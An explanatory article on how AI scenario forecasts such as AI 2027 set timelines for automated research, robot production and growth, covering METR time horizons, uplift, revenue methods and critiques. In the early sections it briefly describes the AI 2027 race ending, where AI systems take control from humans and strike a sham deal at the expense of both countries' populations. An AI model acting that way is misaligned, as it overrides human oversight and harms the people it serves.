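# How long-range AI scenarios forecast robots, economic growth and military power

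## What an AI scenario forecast is and how its parts connect

An AI scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story about one way artificial intelligence could develop and change the world. Its writers try to give plausible details that are specific enough for readers to check later, such as the month when AI takes over programming at the leading company or the number of robots that factories are producing by a given year. The longer stories concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they extend from software to factories, armies and diplomacy.

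*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known AI scenario forecast. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass the best humans at nearly everything. In the "race" ending, AI systems with goals of their own take control from humans. The "slowdown" ending turns out better. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

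The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments) and on comments from more than 100 readers. They reached the race ending this way, without choosing it in advance. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario describe the slowdown ending as harder to write, because the authors were steering towards a good outcome from a difficult start. Because they were aiming for that outcome, the slowdown ending probably deserves less weight as a prediction.

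### Forecasts, foresight sets and recommendations

A probability forecast spreads belief over many possible dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A scenario follows one of the possible timelines and describes what the world would look like along the way, which the probabilities don't.

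A scenario can follow its writers' best guess at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a story has five main steps, and each is 70% likely if the one before it has happened. The chance of all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their scenario is one of many possible futures. They defend the exercise because writing out the whole picture helped them notice connections they had missed, and because people can check concrete claims years later to see who was right.

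Foresight scenarios have a different purpose. They come in sets so that policymakers can test a policy against several possible futures and see where it fails. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, ranging from a technical plateau to an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and so produces better AI. They differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. Each scenario has two endings, which gives policymakers ten to test against.

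The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine drivers, chosen from 25 candidates to be as causally independent of each other as possible. Each driver was phrased as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest. It discarded, for example, an all-out US-China AI race in a world without automated AI research. It also dropped worlds in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers, though it granted that such worlds were not unlikely. The number of scenarios that end badly therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

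The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation, describing "what we think should happen, not what will happen". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that, by stipulation, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by trying to thwart America. The agreement is therefore not evidence of what the authors expect Washington to do. The economic projections are closer to a conditional forecast, an estimate of what would happen if governments adopted the plan. Even with the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, according to the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview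 with Kokotajlo.

Two other single-path scenarios emphasize different parts of the future. In *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2025, AIs do research at unprecedented speed from about 2028, but humans still make the real strategic decisions in the early 2030s. Expensive experiments slow the research, and in other areas intelligence is no longer the bottleneck. *Android Dreams* (2025), whose author drew on experience at the robot developers Optimus and Dyna, focuses on robots. They first take over narrow jobs such as sorting packages, then humanoids learn harder jobs from video of human workers, and by 2045 AI-controlled robots account for half of world GDP.

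### The causal chain

Most of these scenarios follow the same sequence. AI automates AI research, then other cognitive work, then physical work through robots. Industry grows faster as robots build more robots and factories. States use some of that industry to make arms, and governments react. Each step needs its own calculation, and the result is used as the starting point for the next.

| Link | What a forecaster has to estimate | What happens in *AI 2027* (race ending) |
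|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | A range of dates, from trends in what AI can do | 300,000 AI researchers work at 60 times human speed in autumn 2027 |
| AI takes over other cognitive work | The time from automated research to AI that outdoes experts in every field | AI is far beyond human geniuses by mid-2028 |
| Robots take over physical work | A production ramp, from present output and convertible factories | A million new robots a month by the end of 2028 |
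| Industry grows | A doubling time, from what each industry must buy from the others | About one year for a self-sufficient robot economy |
| States turn industry into arms | The share of output that goes to weapons, and the time needed to convert factories | Drone swarms and new missile interceptors by 2029 |
| Governments react | Which choices each government has, and which it has reason to take | Special economic zones in 2028, an arms deal in 2029 |

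The table lists governments last for convenience, but they act throughout the story. The zones, where AI plans production and ordinary regulations do not apply, allow the robot numbers to climb so fast. The 2029 deal turns out to be a sham, a bargain between the two countries' AI systems at the expense of both populations.

People dispute the order of the first three links. Alexander explains the reasoning behind it in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and factory construction and regulation to slow automation. AI would then get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and get a little smarter again, in a process that takes decades. *AI 2027* argues that the shortage of computing power is a weak constraint, because better researchers get more out of the same chips. When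 AI makes research on algorithms four times faster, the AI Futures Project still counts only about a doubling of overall progress, since roughly half of past progress came from more computing power. Even so, *AI 2027* goes from human-level research to superintelligence in about a year, and the robot calculation then begins with superintelligences arriving in an otherwise unchanged world.

In *Android Dreams*, the stages of the forecast overlap. Robots earn billions in wages for narrow tasks and begin making parts for other robots before any AI model can handle an unfamiliar job. A forecaster who prefers this order has to make the research and robot estimates in parallel.

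Robots and automated factories can in turn speed up AI research by building more chips. The AI Futures Project left this feedback loop out of its December 2025 model, along with the automation of the wider economy. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raised this by hand to 60%, largely because of these omissions.

### The milestones

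"Human-level AI" is too vague to date. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, produced a median of 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 when it was about all occupations becoming fully automatable. Forecasters have therefore moved to narrower milestones:

- An Automated Coder (AC) exists when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is the wording of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The December 2025 version asked whether AI, on 5% of the company's computing power, could match the output of all its human coders working without AI.
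- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can automate AI research as a whole. Roughly, a company would prefer such researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The added ingredient is "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. The working test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
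- Superintelligence stands twice as far above the best humans as the best humans stand above the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

For the narrower case of AI research, the group measures the gap between human and superintelligent researchers in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. If the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent one is nine above it.

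Definitions also shift between publications. The headline milestone of the forecasts behind *AI 2027* was the "superhuman coder", which had to match what a company could do with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. An AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, so forecast dates for the two are not interchangeable. All four milestones on the list concern cognitive work, and an AI could pass them before anyone has built a useful humanoid robot, so the physical half of the chain needs separate estimates.

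### Most likely year and median year

The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. For AI the two usually differ, because a milestone can arrive only a little earlier than expected but could arrive decades later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%.

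*AI 2027* depicts artificial general intelligence arriving in roughly the year its authors thought most likely, though their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began and moved to 2028 shortly before publication. The team kept the story's dates rather than rewrite a nearly finished text.

The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with a new median-based figure and reported the difference as a change of mind. The actual change was smaller. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Measured from 2027, the shift looks like nearly four years.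 The dates have moved again since then.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The later links are about growth, which forecasters give as either a rate or a doubling time. A quantity that grows continuously at rate *g* per year doubles in 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At a rate of 0.6 per year, an industrial economy doubles in about 1.15 years, or 14 months.

An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year ends the year 82% larger, not 60%, because the growth compounds within the year. It doubles in about 14 months, while an economy that ends each year 60% larger takes almost 18. The distinction hardly matters at ordinary growth rates, but at the rates in these scenarios, confusing the two shifts each doubling by months, and the errors accumulate.

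Modest-looking differences in growth rates also compound. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150% a year and a Chinese one growing 100%. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one rises by a quarter each year (2.5 divided by 2), so after ten years America's economy is about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. The forecast's step from industrial growth to military power depends on this compounding.

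### How a delay travels down the chain

Each link starts where the previous one ends, so an early delay pushes back everything after it. Suppose a forecaster expects an AC in 2029, superintelligence two years later and large-scale robot production two years after that, in 2033. If the AC slips to 2030, the robots slip to 2034, even though nothing about robotics has changed.

A one-year delay can greatly reduce output at any fixed date. If an industry grows at 0.6 per year, the delay leaves output about 45% lower at every later date for as long as the growth lasts. Likewise, a rival that starts a year behind and grows at the same pace stays at 55% of the leader's size.

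Simple addition may even understate the delay. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early arrival of a superhuman coder and rapid improvement afterwards tend to go together. Of all runs, 17% had a feedback loop at least as aggressive as the one in the model behind *AI 2027*, compared with 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. A late arrival would then usually mean slower improvement afterwards as well. Kokotajlo is unsure about this, because a later arrival would leave far more computing power available by the time AI can use it, and the next stage could then be extremely fast and make up some of the lost time.

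The largest disagreements about dates may concern the middle of the chain. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots. Someone who accepted that estimate and every date in *AI 2027* up to superintelligence, and assumed a prototype in 2028, would expect mass robot labour between 2038 and 2048. *AI 2027* has robot production reaching a million a month by the end of 2028. Alexander himself doubts that superintelligence could convert industry in a year, when the wartime United States needed about three.

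## Setting the date at which AI automates research

Every later date in a scenario depends on when AI takes over AI research. To estimate that date, forecasters choose something they can measure now, guess what its value will be when AI takes over, and extend the trend to that value. The main measures are the length of the tasks AI completes, how much it speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the companies that sell it. The AI Futures Project has used all three, and it feeds the results into a simulation in which better AI speeds up the next round of AI research.

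### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter. METR measured horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

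The extrapolation needs a present horizon, a threshold and a doubling time:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need an 80% horizon of one year, and that the horizon was doubling every 4 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from a horizon of 70 minutes takes 10.7 doublings, or 43 months, which gives September 2029. His previous inputs, a three-year threshold and a 5.5-month doubling time, would have given October 2031. About three quarters of that two-year difference comes from the doubling time, because a slower trend lengthens every doubling, while tripling the threshold adds only 1.6 doublings.

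Nobody knows what time horizon marks the threshold, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder (AC). The forecast dates also depend on how many hours count as a year. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* extends the older trend, in which horizons double every seven months, from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. On that trend, AI would manage tasks that take a person a week by 2028, a month by 2029 and a year by 2031. Those dates fit a year of 8,760 clock hours. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the same trend reaches year-long tasks about 15 months sooner.

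The latest measurements are also noisy. The 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together, but for Opus 4.6 they differ by a factor of ten. One commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* took this as a sign that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. A forecaster who infers a faster doubling time from the last few models may be extrapolating that noise.

### Extrapolating uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that this quantity grows exponentially:

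months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x at the AC milestone. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows.

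| Input changed | Where the alternative comes from | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| 32x at AC | The full AI Futures Model's median | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | METR's May 2026 survey | February 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4x | Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey | September 2027 |
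| Present uplift of 1.2x | Top of the range in METR's trial | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | Bottom of the range in METR's trial | April 2030 |

This method's main attraction is that the date it gives hardly depends on the threshold. But the date depends heavily on the present uplift, and the evidence on that is poor. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers. It found a small speed-up but called the result unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a trial without them probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up.

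Self-reports, by contrast, probably overstate the speedup. In an earlier METR trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement that falls between the trial and survey results. It also relies partly on the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

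The doubling time may be more reliable. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the survey followed an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Exaggeration by staff doesn't affect the doubling time if it stays at a constant factor, but makes it too short if the exaggeration grows, as it might when a company is excited about its newest model.

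Another survey suggests slower growth. Respondents to METR (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The first two figures imply that the gain (the multiplier minus 1) doubles about every seven months. The last two imply about 20 months, which would delay an AC until 2033. These figures aren't directly comparable to coding uplift, because they measure the value of work, which METR expects to rise less than the speed of work. Still, the respondents evidently didn't expect the recent trend to continue.

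Code output is a partial check on all this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and everything else each make up half of a researcher's work and combine multiplicatively, eight times the code implies about 2.8 times the research output (the square root of 8). The true figure could easily be lower, because AI tends to write longer code for the same function and people now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

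### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue has the advantage of reflecting what customers find useful enough to pay for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold.

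The AI Futures Project links revenue to capability instead of to the calendar. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

ECI points to go = 15 × log₁₀(revenue at AC ÷ present revenue)

If a forecaster thinks the leading company will earn ten times its present revenue when an AC arrives, the AC is 15 points away, or one year at the 15 points a year the group assumed in August. But the group expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, and at that pace a tenfold rise takes 14 to 17 months.

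The revenue level that goes with an AC is little more than a guess. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sells instead of keeping for research. A company close to automating its own research might well keep more, and its revenue would lag when the forecast mattered most.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar AC dates in August. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. It deserves some weight, but less than agreement among three independent measurements would, because one person with a well-known view of the timing chose every input. The authors also acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing forecasts.

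### titotal's critique and the AI Futures Model

The original timelines model behind *AI 2027* had two methods, one of which extended METR's 80% horizon to the superhuman coder milestone. The horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The method assigned about 40% probability to an exponential trend and another 40% to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code.

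Titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in under four years, whatever its starting point. For later dates the equation gives meaningless results, such as a complex number for 2030.

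This makes the forecast insensitive to evidence. Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a ten-year horizon, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks, about 80 times shorter. That difference moves the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by less than eight on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, as if current AI could do almost nothing. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

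Titotal also objected that the simulation treated both the starting horizon and the 10% figure as exactly known, despite the wide error bars in METR's data. The arguments for the curve were weak too. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but that would mean true progress was slower than the chart shows, because older models had reached their measured ability longer before release. Another was that recent doublings had been faster, but a one-off gain from training models to act as agents or a switch to a steeper exponential could also explain that.

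Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published, accepted parts of it and disagreed with titotal about method. He dropped the argument about release dates, and an updated version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain. Lifland and his co-authors kept the idea that the trend should eventually bend upwards. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length has no finite horizon, so a trend that leads to such an AI must eventually grow faster than any exponential. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it is, and titotal's criticism of the particular curve stands. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had already moved his own median to 2030 to allow for errors he hadn't found.

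The AI Futures Model replaced the old model in December 2025. It makes the time horizon depend on "effective compute" instead of on the date. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so that an algorithm that halves the training needed for a given ability counts as much as twice the chips. The simulation then runs a loop:

1. The current level of effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do.
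2. AI and human programmers together supply a certain amount of coding labour.
3. That labour, along with research taste and the computing power available for experiments, determines how fast the software improves.
4. Better software and additional chips raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

A run reaches the AC milestone when AI can do all coding tasks by itself. Forecasters originally used the time horizon to determine how much effective compute this takes, and since August they have also been able to use uplift or revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods and gives a range for every input.

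The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The redesign didn't fully remove the difficulty titotal had raised. In August the authors still listed the disputed bend in the horizon trend, now plotted against effective compute, as something that could vastly change the predictions, and this was one of their reasons for turning to uplift.

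Forecasters who use the model adjust its results by hand to try to account for what it leaves out. It assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, which Lifland thinks makes his dates a little too early. Until August, it also assumed that a company could benefit from better algorithms without taking time to retrain its models. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly to allow for problems nobody had thought of.

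### How the forecasts moved

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in 2032 | Less speed-up expected before full coding automation |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster horizon trend; strength of Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | New uplift and revenue methods |
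| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The forecasts span wide ranges around their medians. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. The August forecasts were the first to assume explicitly that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. Only some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, so the August dates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

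The November row is for a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which needs research taste as well as coding ability. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of an SAR before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all considered an SAR likely in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

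### METR's study of Anthropic

Five days earlier, METR had published the results of an unusually close look inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

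The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The annual gain rose from about 15 points to about 29, according to a METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable results and make up most of what benchmarks contain.

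METR then guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR judged that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain it, but the public version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out the evidence for that. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust, though they can still debate the benchmark trend. Much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

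Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

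### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and adding 80% of that 0.9 to the normal pace of 1 gives about the same number, 1.72. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives 1.24 and 2.6, so the 1.7 is much less certain than it looks.

For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), using a doubling as the example. AI is speeding up software improvements but not the growth in training compute, so software has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving software requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter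 equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates an uplift of roughly 10x after several months of this, though she calls the number very uncertain. A 10x uplift means that researchers do everything ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

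By the same reasoning, the August forecasts were far below METR's result. If software normally accounts for half of progress, an overall pace of 1.7 means software is improving 2.4 times as fast, which takes nearly six times the labour even before the easy ideas run out. Kokotajlo's August inputs had coding uplift reaching only about 2.5x by November, and coding is only one part of research. Even his version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

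Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error in both the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. The December 2025 revision had lengthened the timelines largely by assuming less speed-up before full coding automation. If METR's estimate is correct, that speed-up is far greater than the model predicted.

It also puts the AI-driven acceleration about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put overall progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. The acceleration can be ahead of the scenario while overall progress is behind, because some of the measures have little to do with how much AI helps researchers.

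### What the simple models gave in November

The update in November tried several quick extrapolations alongside the main model.

| Method | What it extends | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of their own speed-up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
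| Uplift per ECI point | The growing benefit of each additional point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only the runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it keeps only extreme runs. It uses the old ranges for every input but discards all runs that don't show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. Even the most aggressive version had given that result a probability of less than 4%, and in the runs that remain, AI typically already has the research taste of a median human researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moves the date later, because the runs that fit both figures had been speeding up less steeply. Since the model predicted the November figure so poorly, its forecast is unreliable, and the simpler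 extrapolations probably deserve more weight.

These methods also have problems. The research taste method assumes no further speed-up from automation, which is conservative, but research taste is hard to measure. In preliminary tests by the evaluation group P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. The labour uplift method relies on the self-reports that METR distrusts. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year only if software improvements can sustain the feedback loop without more chips, which is the main point in dispute. Most of the methods also draw on data from a single company, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be.

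### The sceptics' replies

Some observers doubt that the trend has changed as much as METR thinks. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one can argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Anthropic calculates that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but that the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. Mowshowitz replies that the argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Further releases should settle the matter within a year, because scores should rise by about 15 points a year if the jump was a one-off and by 29 or more if the acceleration is real.

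Another reason for caution is that the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, in which case part of the jump is an artefact, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Revenue provides a rough test of whether the extra points correspond to extra usefulness. If revenue still grew tenfold for every 15 points, 29 points a year would mean growth of more than eightyfold. In August, ten months into the faster period, the AI Futures Project still put Anthropic's growth at about tenfold a year. This suggests that gains on well-specified tasks are outpacing gains in work that customers pay for, though revenue could also lag because some models are unreleased or because the company lacks the computing power to sell more.

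Mowshowitz accepts most of METR's findings and still puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates, and that some people have begun to treat a possibility as the baseline. Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. People who follow the field this closely mostly disagree by a few years.

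### Why other experts say 2050

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). It asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, at least 20 years after the AI Futures Project's date for an SAR.

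Part of the gap arises because the two forecasts date different milestones. An SAR has to master only one field, which suits AI unusually well because the work is digital and the companies that build the models know it intimately. The institute's milestone requires every occupation, so its date depends on whichever takes longest to automate. Such differences in wording can change forecasts greatly. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median by 69 years, about three times the gap between the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project.

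On the AI Futures Project's view, though, the choice of milestone accounts for perhaps a year or two of the gap. TED-AI is fairly close to what the institute asked about, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, within about a year of an SAR. The other two decades come from a disagreement about what happens after AI automates research. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to automate the remaining occupations very quickly. Someone who accepts both an SAR in 2027 and the panel's 2050 has to believe that doing so will take more than 20 years.

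The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's study, so its members may since have moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but the panel wasn't asked to assume this, and some members may have allowed for regulation or a pause. On the other hand, the panel's medians assume that the milestone arrives this century. Including any belief that it will come later or never would push them beyond 2050.

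## Estimating how fast robot production can rise

Software can spread to millions of computers overnight, but each robot has to be built. Once forecasters have a date for AI that can do cognitive work, they need two more estimates to cover physical work: when robots will be able to do most manual jobs, and how fast factories can then produce them. It makes sense to start with the second, which has better data. The most detailed estimate comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The paper assumes a sudden leap in what robots can do and estimates how many the world could be making three years later.

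### The 2025 base

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

If humanoid robot production kept growing on its current trend, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want today's humanoids for research or marketing, since the machines can't yet do much useful work, and such purchases are a poor guide to what factory owners would order. The trend for quadruped robots is more reliable because customers use them for practical work such as inspection,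 security and surveillance. Chinese makers now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600.

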